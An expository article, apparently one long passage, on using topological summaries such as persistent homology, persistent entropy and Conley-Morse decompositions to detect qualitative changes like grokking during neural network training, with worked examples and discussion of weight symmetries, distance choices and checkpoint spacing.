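# Topological summaries of neural network training: detecting qualitative changes in learned behaviour

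## Training as movement through a space, and what counts as a change of regime

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Topological summaries of training are compact descriptions of that process. They draw on topology, the study of shape without regard to exact distances, and on dynamical systems theory, the study of how a state evolves under a rule. Researchers compute them in the hope of detecting when a network has changed qualitatively, for instance when it stops memorising its examples and begins to apply a general rule. The main tools are Conley-Morse decompositions, persistent homology and recurrence analysis. For all of them, a change in the summary is different from a change in the network's internal structure, and both are different from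 a change in its behaviour.

### One training step as a map

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the examples. Gradient descent finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves all the weights a little way along it; the learning rate, η, sets how far. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, write one such step as

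W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L(W(t)),

where W(t) is the list of all weights after t steps, L is the loss, and ∇L is its gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight. The right-hand side depends on nothing except the current weights. A training step is therefore a map, a rule that takes any setting of the weights to the next one, and a run is what comes of applying the map over and over to a random starting point. The network in their experiments, a small classifier of iris flowers, has 83 adjustable numbers, so each of its states is a point in an 83-dimensional space and a run is a path through that space.

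In practice, computing the gradient over the whole dataset at each step would be too slow, so stochastic gradient descent estimates it from a small random batch of examples. The same weights can therefore lead to many different next weights, depending on the batch. Popular optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so the state includes these averages as well as the weights.

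The training trajectory is the sequence of states that the model passes through. A researcher can record it as weights, outputs, or activations, which are the values that the internal units take on given inputs. Engineers usually save only occasional copies of the model, known as checkpoints. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. It replaces the loss and therefore the map, so training continues from the old end point under a new rule.

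### Attractors, basins, bifurcations and recurrent sets

A network with a single weight w and loss (w² − 1)² illustrates the main ideas. The graph of the loss has two valleys, with their bottoms at −1 and 1, and a hump at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts anywhere between 0 and 1.8 ends at 1. The point 1 is an attractor, a state (or set of states) that nearby runs move towards and then stay near. The starting points that lead to it make up its basin of attraction. A run that starts at exactly 0 stays there because the slope is zero, but any small change in w sends it into one of the valleys.

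If the learning rate is raised to 0.3, the steps overshoot, and a run that starts near 1 settles into alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14. The switch happens at a learning rate of 0.25, where the valley bottom stops attracting nearby runs and a two-step cycle takes over. This is a bifurcation, a qualitative change in the system's possible long-run behaviour caused by a small change in a parameter. A recurrent set is a region to which the system can keep returning. The resting point at 1, the alternating pair and the unstable point at 0 are all examples, although a run with any noise in it would not stay at 0.

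A network with 83 weights behaves similarly. At a learning rate of 0.01, Danovski and colleagues saw the loss fall steadily. At a rate of 1, the loss still fell close to zero, but unevenly. Runs that began with nearly the same weights separated exponentially at first, and some later seemed to settle into cycles. At a rate of 5, the loss alternated between jumping among three narrow bands and varying irregularly, and the network learned very little.

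Basins are visible in larger networks too. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical image classifiers on identical random batches, and at a chosen step perturbed one copy's weights by an amount of size 10⁻⁷. When they did this before about step 2,500 in VGG-16, a standard image network, the two copies ended up in separate basins, with a ridge of higher loss on the straight line between them, and disagreed on a large share of test images. Later perturbations had far less effect, so the basin a run ends in seems to be largely settled early.

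Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) give the clearest picture of bifurcation in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*. They increased the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and the lowest point of the loss shifted gradually until, at a critical strength, it jumped to another valley. They found five pronounced jumps in a classifier of handwritten digits, and at each one the network lost or gained the ability to recognise particular digits. But they retrained the model to convergence at every regularisation strength. A sudden change within one run at fixed settings is a different event, because the map stays the same and only the state moves. The literature tends to call both events "phase transitions".

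### Shape, destinations and returns

Homology counts the pieces and holes of a shape. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, illustrate it with ten points scattered near a circle. Small discs drawn around the points form ten separate pieces, or connected components. As the discs grow and neighbours overlap, the pieces merge into a single ring, which has one component and one loop around an unfilled hole. As the discs grow further, the hole closes. Persistent homology records the disc sizes, or scales, at which components merge and loops appear and disappear. A loop that survives over a wide range of scales suggests that the points lie around a ring. In a neural network, the points might be vectors, one for each neuron or one for each prompt.

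The shape of a model's internals at one checkpoint gives no information about where the run is heading. A Conley-Morse decomposition addresses this by producing a Morse graph, which shows the recurrent sets of the training map and which sets can lead to which others. The graph covers many possible starting points, so a single run is rarely enough to build one. Recurrence analysis uses a single run to check whether the model returns to earlier states.

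The answers can differ. A model that drifts along the flat floor of a valley may never return to its earlier weights, even though it settled into its basin long ago and the shape of its internals has not changed. None of the answers yet describes how the model responds to an input.

### Grokking, and how to define a behavioural regime

The standard example of a change in kind is grokking, a delayed and fairly abrupt move from memorising the training data to generalising. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12. They trained it on half the table of answers and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect before step 1,000. On the other half, it barely generalised until about step 100,000, and its accuracy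 approached perfection only near step 1,000,000. This climb took up most of the run and looks abrupt mainly on a logarithmic time axis.

Grokking is a clean test case but probably not a typical one. Power and colleagues found that training and test accuracy tend to rise together when the training set is larger. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and the set-up slightly non-standard. In *To Grok Grokking* (2026), Xu, Vardi and Safran proved that grokking occurs even in ridge regression, a classical linear method, and that suitable training settings can lengthen the delay or remove it.

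Calling memorising and generalising two regimes requires a rule that someone else could apply. A behavioural regime is a stretch of training over which the model's measured behaviour stays of one kind. The researcher has to fix the tests, the thresholds and the minimum number of consecutive checkpoints before looking at any topological summary. For modular division, "memorising" could mean accuracy above 99% on the training half of the data and near chance, about 1%, on the other half. "Generalising" would mean accuracy above 99% on both halves. Checkpoints in between would count as transitional.

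The order matters because a researcher with enough tests to choose from will find one that jumps near almost any point in training. Liu and colleagues guard against this in their mathematical framework, which includes a small worked example. They use capability tests registered in advance, and they call a change in homology a "candidate" for a new capability only after it has passed robustness tests, comparisons with null models (data without the effect sought) and a separate check of behaviour.

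### Sudden scores and gradual structure

Even when tests are chosen in advance, the way they are scored can make steady progress look like a sudden change. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Suppose a task requires five digits in a row, and the score is 1 if all five are right and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently, its expected score is p⁵. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the expected score rises much more sharply, from 3% to 33% to 77%. A small test makes the problem worse, because at p = 0.5 the model would more often than not fail all of twenty such questions.

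"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether abilities can seem to appear suddenly because of how they are scored. The GPT-3 family's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong digits, and with more test questions even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. The paper also produces "sudden" abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

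Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a strong warning, but it concerns model size, whereas a regime change happens during training. They also explicitly do not deny that real jumps can occur. Some jumps do seem to remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed checkpoints during training and found a threshold even in graded measures, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also objects that discontinuities remain in modular arithmetic and several other tasks.

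A different reply is to look for a change in internal structure without relying on the score. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. They found that the finished network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating, using sine and cosine waves at five frequencies. Deleting any one of the five from the outputs sharply raised the loss, while deleting everything else lowered it. They then measured how much the network already depended on those five frequencies at earlier checkpoints.

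Training had three phases. Until epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorised. From then until epoch 9,400, the circular method grew steadily inside it while training and test loss stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, removed the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly dropped. Test loss is a graded measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the sudden drop. The structure behind the drop had been forming for 8,000 epochs, so a topological summary that changed at epoch 5,000 could correctly detect a change inside the network but give a false alarm about its behaviour.

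*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the same account of grokking but notes that such measures have a weakness, because researchers typically derive them from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures took much manual work, worked for only one small task and could not predict when the transition would come. Topological summaries are attractive because researchers can compute them without knowing the finished mechanism.

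### What the loss curve and the weights leave out

The loss alone can miss sudden changes in training because it averages over all the examples, and many sharp drops at different times can add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. They split each example's loss into the parts due to movement along particular directions in weight space, and grouped examples whose curves moved together. In one group, 97% of the digits required carrying a 1. When they grouped examples by each example's ordinary loss instead, carries made up only about half of the best group.

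They also report that 35.5% of the groups had a "hidden breakthrough" after the ordinary loss had flattened, compared with none when they grouped by ordinary loss. That figure calls for some caution. They define a breakthrough as the moment when a curve accelerates most, which every curve has, so the figure counts late changes whether or not they were sharp. The main result does not depend on it. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) had already observed clear transitions in a language model's handling of phrases while its overall validation loss fell smoothly. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a shift from fragments to coherent words that is not apparent in the loss curve, though in a single very small model.

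Watching the weights has the opposite fault, because they can move a long way with no effect on behaviour. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weight vector but leaves the network computing exactly the same function. Ordinary training can show a similar but less exact effect. When Danovski and colleagues started twenty copies of a network within 10⁻⁸ of one another at the low learning rate, the copies drifted apart in weight space, yet their loss curves coincided. Switching off single weights after training did a lot of damage in a few cases and almost none in many others.

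Two models with equal loss can still give different answers, because they can make different mistakes equally often. Zhou and colleagues compared their image classifiers more directly by their disagreement rate, the share of test inputs to which two models give different labels.

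## Choosing what to record and how to measure distance

Persistent homology and recurrence analysis both start from distances between points, so a researcher first has to decide what the points are and how to measure the distance between them. In their survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera sort earlier work by whether it examines a network's architecture, its input and output spaces, its internal activations and parameters, or its training. In practice, someone following a training run chooses among the whole weight vector, the cloud of neurons' weight vectors, the cloud of activations and the output distributions.

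### Four objects

The whole weight vector gives one point per checkpoint and is the most complete record, because anyone with the weights can compute the activations and outputs later. It suits questions about whether training has settled or returned to an earlier state, but it is a poor guide to behaviour. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 models agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average, although large barriers of high loss separated them in weight space. A short distance does not guarantee similar behaviour either. *ZeroMAG* (2026) notes that a small weight change Δω alters the outputs by about JΔω, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Two changes of equal size can therefore have very different effects, depending on their direction.

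Treating each neuron's weight vector as a point gives a cloud whose shape can be measured at each checkpoint. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cloud for networks that learn modular addition. Its points are the rows of the embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each number. With modulus 197, the cloud has 197 points in 128 dimensions, and it should contain a loop if the network arranges the numbers in a circle. This kind of cloud requires no test inputs, but it shows only how one layer's weights are organised, not what the rest of the network does with them.

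A cloud of activations has one point per input. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models and ran every checkpoint on the same 750 prompts. They recorded the vector at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each prompt, in five evenly spaced layers. The prompts have to stay fixed, or a change of prompts will look like a change in the model. Activations are closer to behaviour than weights are, but a change in one layer's activations may not affect the model's output.

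The shape also depends on which inputs the researcher picks. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on data with some wrong labels, then compared correctly labelled and mislabelled training images within the same network. They measured the total persistence of loops, which is the sum of the ranges of scale over which each loop exists. At epoch 50, this total was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as large for the mislabelled images, although the network gave only 7–11% of them the wrong label it had been trained on. The difference in geometry therefore did not depend on the network having adopted the wrong labels.

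Output distributions, the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, are the closest of the four to behaviour. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) compared checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models, by the text they generated from fixed prompts. This comparison requires no rule for marking answers right or wrong. But some of the changes came at different points in training for different prompts, and a record of outputs covers only the prompts in it. It can also miss a change in how the model produces its answers if the answers stay the same.

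### Symmetries that mislead weight distances

Reordering the hidden neurons in a layer doesn't change the function the network computes, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. Two separately trained networks can therefore look far apart mainly because their neurons are in a different order. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) handles this by searching for the reordering that brings two networks closest together, then measuring the loss barrier between them again. The problem is smaller within a single run, since each neuron keeps its place in the list. Treating the neurons as an unordered cloud of points avoids the problem altogether.

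Rescaling is harder to deal with. A ReLU unit, the most common kind of artificial neuron, outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the effect. Suppose a unit has incoming weights (3, 4) and an outgoing weight of 2. Changing them to (30, 40) and 0.2 moves the weight vector by a distance of about 45 but leaves the function unchanged. It also makes the unit's activation ten times as large, so the activation cloud changes shape too.

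*Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) analyses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, each hidden neuron's sum of squared incoming weights minus its sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant, so training cannot move between these equivalent settings by rescaling alone. Real training has finite steps and often weight decay, so this difference drifts. Even so, rescaling is probably more of a problem when comparing separate runs than when comparing checkpoints of one run.

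A common but partial remedy is to normalise the rows, dividing each neuron's incoming weight vector by its length. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general rule: if every hidden neuron v has its own scaling factor λ(v), the weight from neuron u to neuron v is multiplied by λ(v)/λ(u). Normalising removes λ(v), which is the same across the row, but not λ(u), which varies by column. For example, the row (3, 4) normalises to (0.6, 0.8). If the first neuron in the layer below doubles its scale, the row becomes (1.5, 4) and normalises to about (0.35, 0.94), although the network still computes the same function. Normalising removes the scaling completely only in the first hidden layer, because the inputs have no scaling factors, and only if the row includes the bias (a constant added to the neuron's input). Normalising also discards real information,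 because a neuron with almost no incoming weight then counts as much as a strong one, even though its direction may be mostly noise.

Transformers have larger symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others, depends on two of its weight matrices only through their product. Any invertible change to one can be undone in the other, and normalising rows does not remove this freedom. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists a similar symmetry for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices. Many pairs B and A give the same update, so anyone tracking a LoRA run in weight space should measure distances between the products BA.

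### Euclidean, cosine and output distances

Euclidean (straight-line) distance depends on both the length and direction of the vectors. If training doubles every activation, it doubles every distance, and the total persistence doubles with no change of shape. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores length. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures rank pairs in the same order, although the lifetimes of the features differ. If all the vectors share a large component, the angles between them are small, which is a good reason to centre the cloud first, as Tang and colleagues did. In high dimensions, the distances between different pairs also tend to become similar, whichever measure is used.

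The choice of distance or normalisation can affect when a change is detected, or whether it is detected at all. Sun and colleagues looked for the checkpoint after which networks trained on partly wrong labels kept a higher total persistence than networks trained on clean ones. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on photographs in ten classes, this checkpoint was epoch 30 with raw Euclidean distance and epoch 20 with cosine distance or any of three normalisations. For a simpler network trained on handwritten digits, it was epoch 30 with raw or cosine distance, but they found no such checkpoint when they rescaled the whole point cloud to a standard size or standardised each coordinate. On photographs in 100 classes, they found none with any method. In a separate comparison, the average length of the activation vectors tracked the amount of label noise slightly better than raw persistence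 did (mean R² of 0.936 against 0.908), so raw persistence may partly reflect scale.

Output-based distances avoid the weight symmetries because equivalent networks have identical outputs. The disagreement rate counts only changes in the predicted label, while Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the full probabilities. The latter is the mean of the Kullback-Leibler divergences (a standard but asymmetric measure of difference) from P to M and from Q to M, where M is the average of the two distributions P and Q. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) notes that the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is a proper distance.

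These two measures can rank the same changes in opposite order. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the preferred answer flips but the Jensen-Shannon distance is only about 0.01. If it rises from 0.51 to 0.99, the answer stays the same and the distance is about 0.43. Recording both makes sense because a user would notice the first change and a study of gradual learning would need to detect the second.

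A large change in outputs may not mark a new regime. With short prompts, Arnold and colleagues found sharp peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 of Pythia's training. The peaks came from single unusual checkpoints, after which the outputs almost returned to what they had been. Comparing groups of six checkpoints on either side of each point averaged out most of this effect, but a peak remained near step 80,000, around the time the weights of one layer were also changing quickly.

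### When neurons can merge

*Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (Yang, Poggio and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how the cloud of neurons can change during training. It treats each neuron as a vector x containing its incoming and outgoing weights. One step moves neuron i from x(i) to x(i) + ηU(i), where η is the learning rate and U(i) is the update the optimiser computes.

They assume that swapping two neurons swaps their updates, which holds for gradient descent and for Adam. They also assume that if the neurons as a whole move by some distance, the updates change by at most K times that distance. For gradient descent, K is the largest curvature of the loss, called its sharpness.

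The proof is short. Let d be the distance between neurons i and j, and imagine swapping them. Each has moved by d, so the whole collection has moved by √2·d. Each of the two updates has changed by the size of U(i) − U(j), a total of √2 times that size. The smoothness condition then means that U(i) and U(j) differ by at most Kd. One step can therefore change the gap between the neurons by at most ηKd, and the new distance d′ satisfies

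(1 − ηK)d ≤ d′ ≤ (1 + ηK)d.

If the learning rate η is below 1/K, the lower bound is positive, so two different neurons can never land on the same point. If η is 1/K or above, the lower bound is zero or negative, so neurons can merge but don't have to. The upper bound holds at every learning rate, so neurons that have become identical stay identical.

Two neurons with one weight each, a and b, and loss K(a − b)²/4 illustrate the mechanism. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a − b by 1 − ηK. The difference halves at every step but never reaches zero when η = 0.5/K, whereas it reaches zero in one step when η = 1/K.

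The critical rate is half the rate 2/K at which gradient descent stops being stable near a minimum. In the earlier one-weight example, the curvature at the minimum was 8, so these rates are 0.125 and 0.25, and the two-step cycle began at 0.25. Under gradient descent, sharpness often rises during training until it is close to 2/η, and by then the learning rate is above the critical value. Yang and colleagues therefore conjecture that training may begin with a phase that preserves topology and move to one that simplifies it, and that grokking could be related to the second phase.

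Their experiments fit the theory but are small. They used neurons with only two or three coordinates, arranged in shapes with holes. Small learning rates bent these shapes, and larger ones changed their topology. They tuned the rates by hand, and in one case the "small" and "large" rates were 0.0008 and 0.0009.

They also trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, with the neurons starting on the surface of a sphere. They counted components, loops and cavities, treating two points as neighbours if the distance between them was at most a quarter of the cloud's diameter. Under gradient descent, the counts stayed the same at a learning rate of 0.02 but changed at 0.5, and the network learned the task at both rates. Under Adam, the counts eventually changed even at the small rate, once the sharpness had risen. They ran no large-scale tests. The theorem may also not apply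 directly to ReLU networks, because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps at zero, so a finite K need not exist.

Persistent homology can change during training even at a small learning rate, where the theorem guarantees that the topology of the set of neurons is preserved. A real network has finitely many neurons, and for a finite set of points "the same topology" means only that distinct points stay distinct. Persistent homology also depends on the distances between them. With ηK = 0.01, the bounds allow a distance to grow or shrink more than 20,000-fold over 1,000 steps. Neurons arranged in a ring could be squashed into a thin ellipse without any two merging, and the persistence of the loop would shrink almost to nothing. So a change in persistence is not evidence that neurons have merged or that the learning rate has passed 1/K.

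### Checkpoint spacing and storage

Networks often change fastest at the start of training. The turning point that Zhou and colleagues found near step 2,500 in VGG-16 came between steps 100 and 500 in ResNet-20, a smaller image network. Malhotra and colleagues saved their smaller models every 5 steps up to step 50, then every 50 steps up to step 300. In one of these models, the topological change peaked near step 20. Saving every 50 steps throughout would have shown this only as a single large jump.

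Saving checkpoints often early in training and less often later is a reasonable default, except in grokking, where the interesting change comes late. Tang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps over 60,000 steps, or 120 in total, so a transition lasting 5,000 steps contains about ten. If the timing of the change is unknown, it is safer to combine frequent early checkpoints with regularly spaced ones for the rest of the run.

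Uneven spacing, however, can make a plot of change per checkpoint jump exactly where the schedule switches, because the distance between successive checkpoints is usually larger over 50 steps than over 5. Dividing by the number of steps does not fully correct this, because noise makes some training steps partly undo earlier ones. The safest comparison uses checkpoints at equal intervals, which may mean dropping some from the densely recorded part. Recurrence analysis also normally assumes equal intervals, even when each checkpoint is reduced to a single number.

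Storage often limits what can be recorded. The table shows the storage needed for a model with 7 billion weights, 750 prompts, activation vectors of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| Record | Calculation | One checkpoint | 100 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 GB | 1.4 TB |
| Adam's running averages | 7 billion × 2 averages × 4 bytes | 56 GB | 5.6 TB |
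| Activations, one layer | 750 × 4,096 × 4 bytes | 12 MB | 1.2 GB |
| Next-token probabilities | 750 × 32,000 × 4 bytes | 96 MB | 9.6 GB |

Activations from five layers at 100 checkpoints take about 6 GB, less than half the size of a single copy of the weights. But they cover only those prompts and layers, and studying others later requires the weights. Adam's averages are needed only to restart training exactly from a checkpoint, which studying the training map would require. With LoRA, the weights take far less space because the frozen part needs saving only once. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an update of rank 16, B and A together have under 1% as many entries as the full matrix, and their product can be rebuilt when measuring distances. For full fine-tuning, a sensible compromise is to save activations and outputs at every checkpoint and the complete weights at perhaps one in ten.

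## Computing persistent homology checkpoint by checkpoint

At each checkpoint, software turns the point cloud into a list of the scales at which pieces and holes appear and disappear. The researcher reduces that list to one or two numbers, which can then be plotted across checkpoints beside the loss and the behavioural test results.

### From a point cloud to a persistence diagram

The usual shape is the Vietoris-Rips complex. At scale r, it has an edge between every two points that are at most r apart, a filled triangle wherever three points are all joined, a filled tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on. These points, edges, triangles and tetrahedra are called simplices, and the complex has one for every non-empty subset of the cloud whose points are pairwise at most r apart. Raising r only adds simplices, so the complexes are nested. Each simplex enters when r reaches its diameter, the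 largest distance between any two of its points.

Homology finds holes by means of boundaries. The boundary of an edge is its two end points, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. In a closed ring of edges the end points cancel in pairs, so the ring has no boundary. It surrounds a hole unless some set of filled triangles has that ring as its boundary. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo, Rucco and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2026), in *Persistent Entropy as a Detector of Phase Transitions*, give the general definition

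H_m = ker ∂_m / im ∂_(m+1),

where ∂_m sends each m-dimensional simplex to its boundary. In words, take the m-dimensional objects that have no boundary, and treat two of them as the same if they differ by the boundary of something one dimension higher. H0 counts connected components and H1 counts loops.

Each feature has a birth, the scale at which it appears, and a death, the scale at which it merges with an older feature or fills in. The persistence diagram lists every feature's birth and death, and a feature's lifetime is its death minus its birth. One component survives at every scale, so its death is infinite. Malhotra and colleagues leave it out of their summaries. In their physics examples, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues set its death to the largest distance in the cloud. H0 figures computed under different conventions are not comparable.

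### A square worked by hand

For example, the four corners of a unit square are four separate components at scale 0. At scale 1, the four sides appear. Three of them join the components into one, giving three H0 deaths, and the fourth closes a loop, giving an H1 birth. At scale √2, about 1.414, the diagonals and all four triangles appear. The two triangles on either side of a diagonal cover the square, so the loop is now a boundary and dies. The H1 diagram is the single pair (1, 1.414), with a lifetime of 0.414.

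If the points move to 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, neighbours still join at scale 1. The H0 diagram is therefore the same as before, and recording only H0 would miss the change. But no loop appears now, because each longer edge enters at the same scale as a triangle that fills the loop it would create.

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two diagrams are. It pairs each point of one diagram with a point of the other, or with the nearest point on the diagonal, where birth equals death, and uses the pairing with the smallest overall distance. The square's loop has no partner in the line's diagram, so it is paired with the diagonal point (1.207, 1.207). The Euclidean distance between the two points is 0.414/√2, or about 0.293. Using the larger of the differences in birth and death instead, as is usual for the related bottleneck distance, gives 0.207.

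The Wasserstein distance also depends on its order. Order 1 adds the distances between matched points. Order 2, which Malhotra and colleagues used, squares them, adds them and takes the square root, while the bottleneck distance keeps only the largest. Losing a hundred loops of lifetime 0.01 gives a distance of 0.707 at order 1, more than twice that from losing the square's loop, but only 0.071 at order 2. Anyone reporting a Wasserstein distance therefore needs to state both the order and the ground distance.

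### Four ways to summarise a diagram

Maximum persistence is the longest lifetime in the diagram, and total persistence is the sum of the lifetimes. Persistent entropy measures how evenly that sum is divided among the lifetimes. Topological velocity is the Wasserstein distance between the diagrams of successive checkpoints. The table gives these quantities for the loops of the unit square, the same square at twice the size, and the line. Its last column is the order-2 distance from the unit square's diagram, which would be the velocity if training moved the points from one arrangement to the other between successive checkpoints.

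| Cloud | Maximum | Total | Entropy | Distance from unit square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0 | 0 |
| Square, doubled | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0 | 0.655 |
| Line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.293 |

Doubling the square's side length doubles its total persistence and produces more than twice as much velocity as destroying the loop does, though the shape stays the same. The optimal pairing between the two squares matches both loops to the diagonal, as if one had died and another had been born. A spike in velocity may therefore mean only that the activations grew, so it makes sense to plot the cloud's average distance on the same axis. Entropy, by contrast, does not change when the loop is destroyed, because it is zero for one loop and, by convention, zero for none.

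Maximum persistence is useful for finding one large structure, such as the circle of numbers in modular arithmetic. Total persistence also includes the many short-lived loops in any irregular cloud, which can outweigh everything else. Tang and colleagues recorded both measures for a simple feed-forward network that learned addition modulo 197. Around grokking, maximum persistence in the embedding rose from about 0.08 to 0.29–0.35, and total persistence rose from about 20 to between 30 and 70. They find the rise in the total more striking, but the maximum rose more relative to its baseline. Because the maximum grew by less than 0.3, the longest-lived loop accounts for almost none of the increase in the total. The rest must come from many other loops or from a general expansion of the cloud.

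Persistent entropy is −Σ p_i log p_i, where log is the natural logarithm and the share p_i is feature i's lifetime divided by the sum of all lifetimes. Four loops with equal lifetimes have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.386. If their shares are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is about 0.59. Multiplying every lifetime by the same number does not change the shares, so entropy does not depend on scale. Its maximum for N features is log N, so dividing by log N gives a version that runs from 0 to 1.

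Short-lived features can greatly raise entropy. One loop of lifetime 1 together with a hundred of lifetime 0.01 has an entropy of about 3.0, far above that of four equal loops, and deleting the short-lived loops reduces it to 0. Random clouds have many short-lived features. In a control by Malhotra and colleagues, a cloud of Gaussian noise with the same size and dimension as their data produced about 238 loops. Its H0 entropy was about 5.07, almost exactly log 159, the maximum for the 159 finite components of a 160-point cloud. The fine-tuned models also had values close to this maximum, so the level of H0 entropy alone gave little information about them.

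Velocity uses the whole diagram and needs no choice of feature. But it is never negative, so a model that changes and then reverts shows two peaks, much like a model that changes twice. Sampling noise also keeps it above zero. Malhotra and colleagues divided their 750 prompts into three groups of 250 and built a separate cloud for each group and layer. They drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 points from each cloud and computed H0 and H1 for each subsample. The prompts and subsamples should stay the same at every checkpoint.

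### When entropy must fall

Researchers often read a fall in persistent entropy as a sign that one structure has come to dominate. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a change must lower the entropy by a definite amount. Their theorem compares two regimes, using a number c between 0 and 1 and whole numbers m, k and S, with 1 ≤ k < m and mc ≤ 1.

In the dispersed regime, at least m features each have a share of at least c. In the condensed regime, the diagram has at most S features, and the k largest together have a share of more than 1 − c. Each condition must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the entropy in the dispersed regime exceeds that in the condensed regime by at least H_disp − H_cond, provided that this difference is positive. The first bound is

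H_disp = (1 − (m−1)c) log[1/(1 − (m−1)c)] + (m−1)c log(1/c).

H_cond is log S if S is less than k. Otherwise it is the larger of log k and

(1−c) log[k/(1−c)] + c log[(S−k)/c].

The proof uses the worst case for each type of diagram. Merging a small share into a large one lowers entropy, so a dispersed diagram has the least entropy when m − 1 features each have a share of exactly c and one feature has the rest. A condensed diagram has the most entropy when its k leading features have equal shares and the others split the remainder equally.

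The theorem applies to the four-loop example with c = 0.2, m = 4, k = 1 and S = 4. Equal shares of 0.25 satisfy the dispersion condition, and a leading share of 0.85 satisfies the condensation condition. The bounds are 1.332 and 0.720, so the theorem guarantees a fall of at least 0.612. The actual fall is 0.80.

The limit on S is hard to meet. With the same c, m and k, the guarantee vanishes once the condensed diagram may contain 65 features, and real diagrams can easily contain hundreds. Researchers therefore discard short lifetimes first. In their experiment on convolutional filters, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues dropped loops shorter than 0.1 to 0.15, which left at most two to four loops in their condensed diagrams. But the cutoff is an absolute length, so it brings back the dependence on scale that entropy had removed. This mattered little in their experiment because they had normalised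 every filter to length 1. With raw activations, if the whole cloud expanded, many more loops could exceed the cutoff and raise the entropy.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because a change that replaces one dominant loop with another leaves the shares, and so the entropy, unchanged. Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues choose c, m and k by searching the same series of diagrams for the values that best combine a large gap with few unclassified checkpoints. This separates two clearly different regimes, but it is not a significance test, which they leave to future work.

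### Zigzag persistence for models that learn and forget

Separate diagrams do not show whether a loop at one checkpoint is the same as a loop at the next. If a loop through one set of prompts disappears while a loop of the same size appears through another set, the two diagrams can be identical, giving a velocity of zero.

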